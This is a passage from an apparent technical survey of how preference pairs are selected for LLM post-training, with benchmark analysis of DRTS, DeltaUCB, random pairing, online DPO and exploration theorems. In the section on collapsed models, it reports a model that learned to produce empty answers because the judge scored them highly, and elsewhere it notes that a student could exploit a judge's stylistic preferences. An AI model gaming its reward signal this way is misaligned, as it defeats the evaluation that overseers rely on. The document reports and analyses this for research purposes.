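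Much of the remaining lead comes from TruthfulQA, where DRTS gained 14.3 points and random pairing 5.6. On GSM8K and IFEval alone, the average gains were 5.3 points for DRTS, 5.1 for the large-over-small rule, 3.3 for DeltaUCB, 2.6 for random pairing, and 0.3 for best against worst. So the rules with wide gaps had no consistent advantage in math and in following precise instructions.

Part of the AlpacaEval 2 gain may come from style. The benchmark's judge is a language model, and the large-over-small rule, which gained the most, took every chosen response from Qwen3 32B. A student could pick up that model's formatting and phrasing without giving better answers. *SP^2DPO* (2026) describes how the benchmark corrects for length by fitting a logistic regression to the judge's preferences and then calculating the win rate as if both answers were equally long. This correction wouldn't remove an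 advantage from bullet points or a confident tone.

### Reward models gained from different pairs

Random pairing produced a weak chat model but a reward model nearly as good as the best ones. The large-over-small rule had the highest chat gain and by far the lowest gain on RewardBench 2.

On their Hugging Face page, Melikidze and colleagues list the gains for each subset of RewardBench 2. The differences between most of the rules come largely from a single subset, called Focus:

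| Rule | Gain on Focus | Average gain on the other five subsets |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMinLCB | −2.5 | 28.1 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2.4 | 26.3 |
| InfoMax | 28.7 | 29.9 |
| UltraFeedback rule | 18.8 | 30.7 |
| Random pair | 20.9 | 29.2 |
| Large over small Qwen | −3.4 | 12.6 |
| DeltaUCB | 55.3 | 29.6 |
| DRTS | 40.8 | 29.2 |
| Best against worst of 30 | 48.3 | 28.5 |

To build Focus, Malik and colleagues had a language model alter each prompt slightly and collected answers to the altered version. Those answers are off-topic for the original prompt, and the reward model has to rank them below an ordinary answer. A reward model can probably learn to penalise answers that miss the question from pairs with terrible rejected responses, but it can't learn this from pairs of two excellent answers.

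DeltaUCB scored 6.1 points higher than random pairing overall, and 5.7 of those points came from the Focus subset. On the other five subsets, the two rules were practically level, and the UltraFeedback rule was slightly ahead of both. Spotting off-topic answers, which Focus tests, is a real skill, but the case for wide quality gaps in reward modeling rests almost entirely on it. Because random pairing did so well, Melikidze and colleagues suggest that diversity matters more than quality gaps for reward models.

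They also attribute the large-over-small rule's poor reward model to a lack of diversity, since the rule always compares the same two models. This fits Curci and colleagues' objection that fixed pairs of models teach a reward model those models' habits. A reward model can lower its training loss by learning to recognise Qwen3 32B's style, but that would help little on RewardBench 2, where the responses come from 20 models and some human writers.

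A high score on RewardBench 2 doesn't guarantee that a reward model will train a good chat model. Malik and colleagues found that results could suffer badly when the reward model and the chat model came from different families. Melikidze and colleagues tested their reward models only on the benchmark and didn't use them for further training.

### Luck and tuning

When Melikidze and colleagues reran the two gap rules with five random seeds, both did worse on average than in the main results. The responses and the judge's scores stayed the same, so only the selection and the training could vary.

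| Rule | Chat gain, main result | Chat gain, five seeds | RewardBench 2 gain, main result | RewardBench 2 gain, five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRTS | 12.7 | 11.4 ± 0.6 | 31.2 | 27.7 ± 2.5 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 10.1 ± 0.6 | 33.9 | 28.2 ± 1.1 |

The chat result still holds, since both rules gain more than twice as much as random pairing. But the advantage in reward modeling disappears, because random pairing gained 27.8 points in its one reported run. A separate DRTS run, from the test of different candidate pools, had a chat gain of 11.2, which also suggests that the main figure was somewhat high by chance.

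Tuning probably explains part of the difference. Melikidze and colleagues tried up to 12 combinations of settings for the helper under each adaptive rule and kept the one that did best on the benchmarks, separately for chat and for reward modeling. Random pairing doesn't use the helper, so it had nothing to tune at this stage. Even if all 12 combinations were equally good, the best of 12 runs would score on average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. For DRTS that is about 1 point on chat and 4 on RewardBench 2, close to the drops in the table.

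This kind of luck would explain only about 2 of the 5.7 points DeltaUCB lost on RewardBench 2. The repeated runs may have used the settings tuned for chat, but Melikidze and colleagues don't state the settings.

These runs also show that the significance thresholds are too low for adaptive rules. The chat threshold of 0.8 points is based on retraining on a fixed dataset, but two DRTS datasets that differ only in their seeds would typically produce models about that far apart.

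### One-sixth of the pairs, in scored responses

According to the abstract on the conference's website, the pipeline can match or beat fixed rules "with as little as one-sixth of the annotated data". The figure comes from training on parts of each dataset. Melikidze and colleagues found that DPO training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB produced a better chat model than training on 60,000 pairs from random pairing, the UltraFeedback rule or the three other adaptive rules.

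In scored responses, the saving depends on which fixed rule we compare with:

| Dataset | Pairs | Scored responses |
|---|---|---|
| DRTS or DeltaUCB, for a chat model | 5,000 to 10,000 | 10,000 to 20,000 |
| DRTS or DeltaUCB, for a reward model | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| Random pair | 60,829 | 121,658 |
| UltraFeedback rule | 60,829 | 243,316 |
| Best against worst of 30 | 60,829 | 1,824,870 |
| Large over small Qwen | 60,829 | 0 |

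At 10,000 pairs, the gap rules need about a sixth as many scores as random pairing and a twelfth as many as the UltraFeedback rule. If 5,000 pairs are enough, both fractions halve. The pipeline still has to generate 30 responses for every prompt, while random pairing needs only two.

The claim doesn't extend to the large-over-small rule, which needs no scores, so an adaptive rule can't save labels compared with it. The large-over-small rule also had the highest chat gain under DPO. If the only goal is a chat model trained with DPO, these results give little reason to use a judge.

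For reward modeling, adaptive selection needed about 40,000 pairs to match the full datasets built with fixed rules. That required about a third fewer scores than random pairing and two-thirds fewer than the UltraFeedback rule. The reward-model results varied so much between seeds that even the smaller saving is uncertain.

The comparison behind the one-sixth figure also uses full-sized random datasets. It shows that 10,000 wide-gap pairs beat 60,000 random ones, but not whether fewer random pairs would perform about as well as 60,000. If the benefit of random pairs levels off early, they would, and choosing wide-gap pairs would save fewer labels.

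### Other ways of training on the same pairs

The ranking of the rules changes under training methods other than DPO. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the chat experiment with two alternatives. One of them, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss, which trains the model toward a set margin between the two responses instead of an ever wider one.

The other method is SimPO, which *SimPO* (2024) introduced. It drops the frozen reference model and uses the average log-probability per token as its reward. In the notation of the DPO loss, with |w| and |l| for the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses in tokens, the loss that *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) sets out is

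L = −E[ log σ( (β/|w|) log π(w|x) − (β/|l|) log π(l|x) − γ ) ]

Melikidze and colleagues set β to 2 and the target margin γ to 1.2. With these values, a pair keeps at least half of its maximum weight until the chosen response's average log-probability per token is 0.6 higher than the rejected one's. The table gives the average gain on the four chat benchmarks.

| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
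| MaxMinLCB | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 12.8 | 10.3 |
| InfoMax | 1.6 | −26.4 | 1.3 |
| UltraFeedback rule | 3.6 | 13.5 | 18.1 |
| Random pair | 4.6 | 12.3 | 16.6 |
| Large over small Qwen | 13.7 | 9.8 | 14.5 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 12.6 | 17.5 |
| DRTS | 12.7 | 15.8 | 18.1 |
| Best against worst of 30 | 11.1 | 15.1 | 14.8 |

Under SimPO, the UltraFeedback rule tied with DRTS, and random pairing was only 1.5 points behind. That gap could easily be chance, because scores varied more between seeds with SimPO and IPO (standard deviations of 1.5 and 1.1 points). Random pairs with SimPO also scored higher than DRTS pairs with DPO, so a developer who already had a randomly paired dataset could have raised this average more by changing the training method than by buying new labels.

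However, most of that improvement is on AlpacaEval 2. Without it, DRTS gained 7.0 points under SimPO, compared with 5.7 for random pairing and 5.3 for the UltraFeedback rule. Under IPO, DRTS gained 6.4 points, random pairing 2.7 and the UltraFeedback rule 4.1. DRTS had the highest average on these three benchmarks under all three training methods, although the best-against-worst rule nearly matched it under IPO. DRTS and DeltaUCB also got close to their best results with far fewer pairs than random pairing and the UltraFeedback rule, which needed large datasets.

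A selection rule can work very badly with a particular training method. Training with IPO on pairs selected by InfoMax reduced the model's GSM8K accuracy from 75.8% to 0.1%. Double Thompson sampling did much better with IPO and SimPO than with DPO, but the model trained with SimPO on its pairs lost 14.7 points on IFEval.

The DPO training may have been too weak to benefit much from pairs with narrow gaps. Geng and colleagues report that the official DPO version of Tülu 3, trained on the model's own preference data, scores 32.8% on AlpacaEval 2, up from 12.2% for the starting model. Melikidze and colleagues trained the same starting model on that data and gained only 2.0 points. Pan and colleagues, also starting from this model, reached 33.6% with UltraFeedback prompts and pairs whose rejected responses were nearly as good as the chosen ones. Random pairing reached 16.0% in this experiment.

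The teams may have used slightly different versions of the benchmark, and Pan and colleagues used different responses. Still, a difference of 20.6 points against 2.0 is hard to attribute to measurement. If stronger DPO training would have gained more from ordinary pairs, the wide-gap rules' lead under DPO comes partly from this training set-up.

### Other prompts

Melikidze and colleagues also ran the nine rules on three other sets of prompts. The first has 80,000 prompts from Skywork, a preference dataset designed for reward modeling. The second adds the UltraFeedback prompts to these, and the third has 272,000 prompts from the Tülu 3 preference data. Each cell gives the chat gain under DPO, then the gain on RewardBench 2. The first row shows results for the response pairs that came with the prompts.

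| Rule | Skywork | Skywork and UltraFeedback | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 4.4 / 37.7 | 4.1 / 37.8 | 4.3 / 29.7 |
| Random pair | 3.3 / 22.3 | 4.1 / 26.9 | 5.2 / 36.0 |
| UltraFeedback rule | 4.8 / 23.4 | 5.4 / 24.0 | 5.1 / 34.3 |
| Best against worst of 30 | 10.8 / 32.5 | 12.5 / 32.5 | 13.8 / 34.4 |
| Large over small Qwen | 14.9 / 12.9 | 14.5 / 15.3 | 12.4 / 8.5 |
| DRTS | 10.1 / 25.6 | 8.8 / 30.9 | 10.7 / 34.8 |
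| DeltaUCB | 9.5 / 26.2 | 10.5 / 29.2 | 11.4 / 38.3 |

On every prompt set, DRTS and DeltaUCB produced better chat models than random pairing or the UltraFeedback rule did. The other three adaptive rules gained at most 2.0 points on chat on any set, so their poor results weren't limited to the UltraFeedback prompts.

But the best-against-worst rule had a higher chat gain than both of Melikidze and colleagues' rules on all three of these sets, so their claim that the two consistently outperform existing rules is too strong. Over all four sets of prompts, the best-against-worst rule gained an average of 12.1 points on chat and 32.8 on RewardBench 2, compared with 10.9 and 31.9 for DeltaUCB and 10.6 and 30.6 for DRTS. The two adaptive rules therefore achieved roughly nine-tenths of its gains with one-fifteenth as many scores, or about 544,000 instead of 8.2 million for the Tülu 3 prompts.

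The lead over random pairing on the Tülu 3 prompts is smaller without AlpacaEval 2. The chat gains there are 5.5 points for random pairing, 7.5 for DRTS and 9.2 for best against worst. (The paper's results table gives DRTS a gain of 1.2 points on TruthfulQA for these prompts, but the 11.8 on the Hugging Face page is the figure that fits the reported average.)

The reward-model results are again less clear. On the Tülu 3 prompts, random pairing beat DRTS and the best-against-worst rule and came within 2.3 points of DeltaUCB. On the Skywork prompts, none of the nine rules came within 5 points of the pairs Skywork curated for reward modeling.

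### A pool without weak models

With only the 15 largest models in the pool, DRTS gained 1.7 points on chat under DPO. Random pairing from the full pool gained 4.6, using the same number of scores and no helper model. Removing the weak models therefore reduced DRTS's gain by more than its full-pool advantage over random pairing.

The 15 smallest models did much better. This fits Geng and colleagues' finding that, under DPO, making the chosen responses much better than the student's own adds little as long as the rejected ones are clearly worse. A developer who can run only a few models would do better to include some very small ones than to pick the strongest.

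Melikidze and colleagues didn't run random pairing on the restricted pools, so it isn't known whether DRTS would have kept any advantage there. The very weak responses also disappear when the model being trained writes all the candidates itself, as in *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), which compares active selection with random pairing.

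## When the model being trained writes the candidates

When the model being trained writes every candidate, the answers differ only because it samples words at random. Most are about equally good, and many say the same thing in slightly different words, so rules that select pairs with wide quality gaps have few pairs to choose from.

An on-policy pool also changes during training. The thirty models that Melikidze and colleagues used stay the same from the first batch to the last, but a model in training writes different answers after every update. Early labels may then describe answers the model no longer gives, so developers have to alternate between labeling and training.

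In return, the labels concern answers the model really gives. On-policy pairs also avoid the problem that Curci and colleagues found in large-over-small datasets. One model writes both answers, so the student can't lower its loss by telling two models' habits apart. (It can still pick up a habit that the judge happens to favor.)

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) studies an intermediate arrangement, in which the starting model writes all the candidates and developers choose the pairs before collecting any labels. The paper also describes PILAF, a method that changes how the model generates its answers instead of choosing among finished ones. Developers can do this only when they control the model that writes the candidates.

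### A tenfold saving and where it came from

Asghari and colleagues report the largest saving from on-policy selection so far. They trained Google's Gemma 9B on up to 200,000 prompts, with one pairwise comparison each. A reward model built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices stood in for the judge. They used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert its scores for the two answers into each answer's probability of winning, then drew the winner at random according to those probabilities.

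They compared four methods:

| Method | Model that writes the answers | Pair sent to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Two random answers |
| Periodic | A version retrained every 25,600 labels | Two random answers |
| Online | A version updated every 64 labels | Two random answers out of 16 |
| Information-directed | A version updated every 64 labels | The most uncertain pair out of 16 |

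The last method uses the variance rule, which picks the pair whose predicted winner varies most across the reward ensemble. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched the win rate that the offline method reached with 200,000. Win rates were measured against the starting model on 1,000 new prompts, and the same simulated judge decided the winners.

This tenfold saving comes from more than the choice of pairs. Unlike the offline method, the online method trains the model while labels arrive and shows the judge answers from the current version. Only the step from online to information-directed isolates pair selection, although the reward model's final layers also differ between those two methods (larger layers didn't help the other methods). Asghari and colleagues write that online learning and guided exploration each bring "enormous gains". They plot both curves but give a number only for the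 combined saving, so we don't know how much of it an online method with random pairs would have achieved.

The online methods also needed a fix unrelated to selection. In the basic version, the reward model predicts the probability p that one answer beats the other, and training changes the first answer's probability in proportion to p − ½. Each pair counts in both orders, so at p = 0.6 one answer gets a signal of +0.1 and the other −0.1. Models trained this way improved at first, then deteriorated sharply. Adding a small positive constant to every signal prevented this. With an illustrative constant of 0.02, the signals become +0.12 and −0.08. Both online methods in the comparison include this change and the offline method doesn't need it, so an older online method with random pairs might have done much worse.

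The labels in this system train only the reward model. The language model learns from the reward model's predictions, both on the labeled pair and on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of the 16 answers. After each batch, the language model also trains on the two best and two worst answers to each of 64 unlabeled prompts. It can therefore train on pairs that were never labeled, whereas a fixed DPO dataset has to use the same pair for labeling and training.

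### Why choosing among similar answers can help

Sixteen answers make 120 possible pairs, and when one model wrote them all, many of those pairs contain two nearly identical answers. Asghari and colleagues illustrate this with a reading-comprehension prompt about Executive Order 6102, a 1933 order against hoarding gold. The prompt includes an article and asks for the main reason behind the order.

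The least informative pair consists of two one-sentence answers that differ in little more than "main rationale" and "main reason". Both correctly state that the order allowed the Federal Reserve to increase the money supply. The answers in the most informative pair reach the same conclusion, but one lists background on the gold standard and the Depression, while the other quotes the article and explains the rule that gold had to back 40% of the currency. A verdict on this pair shows which kind of explanation the judge prefers, and that preference could apply to many other prompts.

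How much the variance rule can save depends on how often random pairing would pick near-copies like these. The researchers chose extreme examples, so we can't estimate that frequency from them.

### The 1,000-fold figure is a projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method would need only 1 million labels to match offline training on 1 billion. They fitted the same formula to the win rates of both methods:

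w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

Here w is the win rate after n labels, a is the number of labels at which w reaches 50%, and b controls how fast w rises. Each method has its own a and b.

For the projection to hold, the matching number of offline labels has to rise from 200,000 to 1 billion, a factor of 5,000, as the information-directed method goes from 20,000 labels to 1 million, a factor of 50. Under the formula, this requires b to be about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed method as for the offline one. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at 1 million labels would be about 230-fold rather than 1,000-fold.

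The estimate also depends on the offline curve keeping its shape out to 5,000 times as many labels as anyone collected. The formula assumes that both methods would approach a 100% win rate given enough labels, and a curve that levels off earlier would change the estimate completely. The measured result is the tenfold saving, which applies to the whole system.

### Random pairs against an active rule

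*Random Is Hard to Beat* compares random and active selection of response pairs during online training. The researchers first trained Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to imitate the chosen responses in a preference dataset. They then used online DPO, in which the current model writes new answers and trains directly on the pairs selected for labeling. Each experiment used three random seeds and about 10,000 examples from Anthropic's harmlessness data, its helpfulness data or UltraFeedback.

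The judges included DeBERTa, a small, weak reward model; Skywork, a stronger one; Beaver, which focuses on safety; and three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5. In each experiment, the researchers used the same judge to supply the labels and to measure the trained model's win rate against its starting point. As a separate check, they measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model. It won all six that used a GPT-5 judge:

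| Task | Judge | Model | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.4% | 49.1% |

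The researchers conclude that active selection brings little or no benefit, but it did harm in these six cases. With two of the judges, the actively trained Qwen2.5-7B was no better than the model it started from. Active selection also took about 20 times as long per round.

### Collapsed models with high win rates

Active selection led by more than 5 points in five of the 27 combinations. In all five, the random runs varied widely between seeds. For example, Llama-3.2-3B, trained for harmlessness with the DeBERTa judge, averaged 73.7% under random selection with a standard deviation of 38.7 points, against a steady 96.5% under active selection. Two random runs at 96% and one at 29% would give that average and spread. So active selection probably avoided a failed run rather than improving a typical one.

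Some of these failures were severe. In one case, Gemma-2B learned from the Beaver judge to write shorter and shorter answers. The average length fell from 206 characters to 59 after 200 training steps, and by step 500 every sampled answer was empty. Its win rate had risen above 70% because the judge scored an empty answer above an ordinary one. Other models gave fluent replies that had nothing to do with the prompt.

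The benchmark scores show such collapses. For Gemma-2B on the harmlessness task, random selection lowered average accuracy by 9.6 points with the Beaver judge and 12.4 with DeBERTa, while active selection left it almost unchanged. The researchers suggest that active selection may make training steadier for fragile models.

The full results support this only weakly. On UltraFeedback with the Skywork judge, Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points under both selection rules. With DeBERTa on the same task, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points under active selection and gained 1.1 under random. Judging from the averages and standard deviations across all 27 combinations, about six of 81 runs appear to have collapsed under random selection and three of 81 under active selection, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

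### What the active rule selected

The active rule in *Random Is Hard to Beat* works in two stages. It first keeps the prompts for which the model's own answers have the highest entropy, estimated from M sampled answers:

H(x) ≈ −(1/M) · Σ log π(yₘ|x)

From those prompts it keeps the pairs with the largest absolute difference in implicit reward.

Neither stage measures uncertainty about which answer is better. A request for a poem has high entropy because there are many ways to write one, and labels won't reduce the entropy. The formula as printed also sums the log-probabilities of all the words without dividing by length, so prompts with long answers score higher.

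Training starts from the reference model, so every implicit reward margin is zero at first and the second stage has no basis for choosing between pairs. Later, a wide margin means that the model already strongly favors one answer. If the implicit rewards predict the judge's verdicts accurately and the favored answer wins with probability p, the pair's average weight in the DPO loss is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 at a margin of 0 but only 0.09 at a margin of 3. If the implicit rewards are unrelated to the verdicts, the average weight is 0.5 at every margin. By this measure, the rule would beat random selection only if the model were wrong more often than right.

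These pairs may change the model less, which would explain both the lower win rates and the smaller number of collapses. This is a guess, because the researchers didn't report how much each model changed during training.

### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from different baselines. The tenfold saving is relative to offline training, while random selection in *Random Is Hard to Beat* already benefits from online learning. The closest comparison in the Google DeepMind experiment is between its online and information-directed methods. Asghari and colleagues report a gain from selection there too, so some disagreement remains.

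The most likely reason for the difference in results seems to be the kind of uncertainty each team measured. An ensemble of reward models can distinguish an unfamiliar pair from a tie, while entropy and implicit margins can't. But neither team tried the other's rule, and no experiment here compares the two on the same model and prompts. The choice of acquisition rule made a large difference for Melikidze and colleagues, though they used a pool of thirty models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* tested only one active rule and lists others as future work.

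A separate reward model may also matter, because an informative label can improve its predictions on thousands of other pairs, which then train the language model. In online DPO, a label affects the language model only through its own pair. Asghari and colleagues tested part of this explanation. Their best attempt at updating the language model without a reward model beat offline training but fell well short of their online method. This result shows that the reward model helps online learning, but it does not show that pair selection stops working without one.

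The amount of data is a weaker explanation. The Google experiment had 20 times as many prompts, but its headline saving appeared before 20,000 labels, only about twice as many as the other team used. If the advantage of active selection grows with the number of labels, 10,000 may be too few to show it. Neither team reran the other's method with only the amount of data changed. The models also differ in size, and nobody has repeated either experiment with a model of 70 billion parameters or more.

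The two teams also evaluated their models differently. Both measured win rates with the same judge that supplied the labels, but only *Random Is Hard to Beat* checked for collapse on standard benchmarks. A high win rate in the Google experiment could in principle hide some damage, although its judge was a much larger model than Gemma 9B and probably harder to exploit than DeBERTa. The effect of the judge is the only explanation that has been tested directly. On UltraFeedback, random selection beat active selection for all three small models when DeBERTa was the judge, but lost for all three when Skywork was the judge.

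*Random Is Hard to Beat* offers another explanation, that a modern model's own answers are already so informative that a random pair is good enough. The paper doesn't test this by changing the candidate pool. The Google examples suggest otherwise, since in them one model writes near-copies that a good selection rule would avoid.

### Does the model need to explore on purpose?

A selection rule can only send the judge answers that the model has written. Theorists therefore disagree about whether the model should write unusual answers on purpose or whether ordinary sampling provides enough variety. Ordinary sampling, which theorists call greedy sampling, fits a reward model to the labels collected so far, trains the language model on that reward model as if it were correct, and samples new answers from the result.

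The theorems assume a standard training goal, which is to maximise

average reward − β · KL(π, πref)

KL measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from the reference model's, and β is the same setting as in the DPO loss. The best possible model for a reward function r gives each answer y to a prompt x a probability proportional to πref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, this formula prevents training from multiplying or dividing any answer's probability by more than exp(1/β). When β is 1, an answer that the reference model gives 1% of the time keeps a probability of at least 0.37%. The model therefore keeps sampling every kind of answer it started with, which eventually exposes mistakes in the reward model.

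This gives a bound on the regret, which is the model's total shortfall from the best possible model over T rounds of labeling. Under greedy sampling, the regret grows only in proportion to log T. From 1,000 to 1 million rounds, log T doubles, while √T, the typical rate for problems without the KL term, grows about 32-fold. Earlier methods had reached log T for Bradley-Terry preferences through optimism, which treats uncertain answers as better than they currently look so that the model tries them.

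But the bound also contains a factor of exp(1/β). At a β of 0.1, the guaranteed minimum for the 1% answer falls to about one in 2.2 million. In small simulations with six possible answers and a β of 1, Wu and colleagues found that greedy sampling and optimism improved at similar rates, though optimism had slightly lower regret.

### The case for optimism

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that online DPO can fail when β is small. Their example has just two possible answers, and the reference model almost never gives the better one. If β is below about 0.087, there is a reference model for which online DPO has a constant chance of staying at least 1/8 short of the best score for

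½ · exp(1/(8β))

rounds. That is only 6 rounds at a β of 0.05, but about 134,000 at 0.01. The better answer simply never comes up, so the judge never gets to prefer it.

Their method, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss:

α · Σ log π(ỹᵢ)

The answers ỹᵢ are samples from a fixed model, normally the reference. Minimising the loss now also lowers the probability of these familiar answers, which pushes the model toward other answers. The number of labels XPO needs now depends on how well some single distribution could cover all the answers the candidate models might give, even if the reference model covers them badly. It no longer depends explicitly on exp(1/β). In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched other versions of DPO with much less preference data.

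Optimism can also waste labels. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows this with two small examples. In the first, a method called VPO has an uncertain estimate of how two poor answers compare with a third, better one. Its optimism makes it favor the two poor answers, and because it samples both sides of each comparison from the current model, it keeps comparing them with each other and learns nothing about the third. With probability at least 16%, this lasts for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with 1/β.

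XPO compares an answer from the current model with one from the reference model. Suppose a prompt has two good answers and one bad one, and the reference model nearly always gives the bad one. The current model's answer then nearly always wins, so the labels show that both good answers beat the bad one but not which of the two is better. Fixed rules that pair a strong model with a weak one waste labels in the same way.

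Li and Yan propose comparing the current model's answers with those of the version just before it, which also improves during training. They prove a regret bound without exponential factors, but only for a single-prompt setting, and they report no experiments. Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, start from a different method but also draw one answer from a newer version of the model and one from an older version.

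### How far the theorems conflict

The positive and negative results for greedy sampling are compatible because both contain a factor that grows exponentially as β shrinks. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) works out where the positive results give way to the negative ones. Any two models that the training formula can produce differ in an answer's probability by at most a factor of exp(2/β). The reward model's average error on the current model's answers is therefore at most exp(2/β) times its error on the answers already collected. That error shrinks like 1/t after t rounds, so its sum over T rounds grows like log T.

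They compare this with a bound for optimism that grows with the eluder dimension d, which measures how often a new comparison can still surprise a learner that fits all the earlier ones. Greedy sampling has the better guarantee when

exp(2/β) · log T < d

up to constant factors. With 10,000 rounds and a d of 1,000, β has to be above roughly 0.43. At a β of 0.1, a common choice for DPO, d would have to exceed 4 billion. A small simulation with three prompts and three answers showed the same shift, with lower regret for greedy sampling at large and moderate values of β and for optimism at very small ones.

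These are upper limits on regret, so a worse guarantee doesn't mean greedy sampling does worse at a β of 0.1. The value of β also means little without the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, argues that greedy sampling looks worse than it is because regret is measured over the model's whole distribution of answers. If regret measures only whether the reward model ranks the best answer first, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long training continues. The proof assumes that the best answer to every prompt beats all the others by some minimum margin. This assumption is hard to accept for on-policy pools, where many answers differ only in wording.

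None of these theorems exactly covers the method of Asghari and colleagues. Their language model gets no bonus for unusual answers, so it samples greedily in the theorists' sense, and the method explores only by choosing among 16 finished answers. Sampling 16 answers instead of 2 widens the search without using more labels. An answer that the model gives 1% of the time appears in about 15% of pools of 16, compared with 2% of pools of two. But an answer that it gives once in a million times would appear in only about one in 62,500 prompts.

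## Spreading labels evenly over prompts

Besides fixing a rule for picking pairs, most pipelines collect the same number of labels for every prompt. Melikidze and colleagues use adaptive rules to choose which two of 30 responses to judge, but they still collect two scores for each of the 60,829 UltraFeedback prompts. Asghari and colleagues likewise collect one comparison per prompt.

Spreading labels evenly over prompts is wasteful if some prompts have more predictable outcomes than others. Singhal and colleagues measured this variation in AERO, where the 20 members of a reward ensemble vote for the best answer to each prompt. On average, the vote was unanimous for at least a tenth of the prompts in a batch. In the most contested tenth, the votes were at least as scattered as 10 for one answer, 6 for another and 4 for a third.

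### The prompt that random sampling misses

A project that can't afford a label for every prompt usually labels a random sample. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, prove that this can leave a serious error. Their theorem assumes a project has N prompts and a budget of T comparisons, where T is much smaller than N. The project draws prompts uniformly at random and may compare any two responses to each. It then fits a Bradley-Terry reward model by maximum likelihood, and its policy always gives the response with the highest estimated reward. The policy's shortfall is the most true reward it loses on any single prompt.

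The proof builds an example in which the reward is a weighted sum of two known features. Every prompt has just two responses, so there is only one pair to compare and no rule for picking pairs can help. Write z for the features of the better response minus those of the worse one, and θ* for the true weights:

- for N − 1 ordinary prompts, z = (1, 0)
- for one exceptional prompt, z = (−1/2, √3/2)
- θ* = α · (1/2, √3/2), with α = 2 log(N − 1)

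Multiplying z by θ* gives a reward gap of α/2 for both kinds of prompt. With this choice of α, the better response wins any comparison with probability 1 − 1/N. The error then arises in four steps:

1. The random sample misses the exceptional prompt with probability (1 − 1/N)^T.
2. If it does, the better response wins all T comparisons, also with probability (1 − 1/N)^T.
3. Every label now shows that the first feature is good, and no label concerns the second. Among all weights of length α or less, the maximum-likelihood estimate is (α, 0).
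4. For the exceptional prompt, this estimate predicts a gap of −α/2. The policy therefore gives the worse response and loses α/2, or log(N − 1).

The first two events happen together with probability at least 1 − 2T/N. With 10,000 prompts and 500 labels, the policy therefore fails on the exceptional prompt at least 90% of the time, and its response is 9.2 reward points worse than the alternative.

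Das and colleagues propose a method called APO, which picks the prompt and pair with the highest value of

√(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

where H adds up the Fisher information from the comparisons made so far, plus a small constant term. A label on one ordinary prompt lowers the score of all the others like it, but the exceptional prompt keeps most of its score, so APO labels it next. If the better response wins both comparisons, those two labels are enough for maximum likelihood to recover θ* exactly.

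### How far the theorem reaches

The shortfall is the loss on the worst prompt. In the example with 10,000 prompts, the policy answers 9,999 correctly, and its average loss is less than 0.001 reward points. A benchmark that averages over prompts would barely show the error, but it could matter if the prompt answered incorrectly concerned something dangerous.

The theorem also doesn't cover pipelines that label every prompt once, as most UltraFeedback pipelines do, because they would label the exceptional prompt. These pipelines waste budget on predictable labels.

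Real language models differ from the example in other ways. The exceptional prompt depends on a feature that no other prompt reveals, whereas a language model represents text with thousands of overlapping features. The policy in the theorem also maximizes the estimated reward without constraint, while DPO and similar methods keep a model close to its reference model, so a model that started with a good answer to the exceptional prompt might keep it.

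Das and colleagues prove that APO's shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to √(κ/T), where κ is again the largest possible value of 1/[p(1 − p)]. But in their example κ is about N², so with N = 10,000 prompts and T = 500 labels, √(κ/T) is about 447, far above the 9.2 points that the policy could lose. The guarantee is therefore too loose to show that APO avoids the error, even though two labels are enough to avoid it.

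The experiments used a simplified version of APO's score that depends on which pairs the project has already chosen but not on the judge's verdicts. A developer could therefore work out the whole order of purchases before buying any labels. The practical version is a fixed rule, and any gain over random sampling comes from covering more varied comparisons, not from learning from labels.

In a small test, GPT-2 wrote film reviews and a sentiment classifier labeled the more positive ones as preferred. A reward model trained on the 5% of 5,000 pairs that APO chose ranked new pairs more accurately than one trained on a random 40%. In a second test, with Google's Gemma 2B and Anthropic's dialogue data, the model trained with APO beat the one trained on random pairs in 60% of comparisons. However, Das and colleagues had filled more than half of the second pool with pairs whose responses were nearly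 tied, and they expected random sampling to do badly on it.

### Letting an ensemble vote on which prompts to label

AERO keeps every prompt in training but pays for labels on only some of them. It processes 128 prompts at a time and begins with the vote described above. If a fraction pⱼ of the ensemble votes for answer j, the vote entropy is

−Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

This is 0 for a unanimous vote, 0.42 for a 17-to-3 split, and 0.69 for an even split between two answers. The median prompt is close to the 17-to-3 split.

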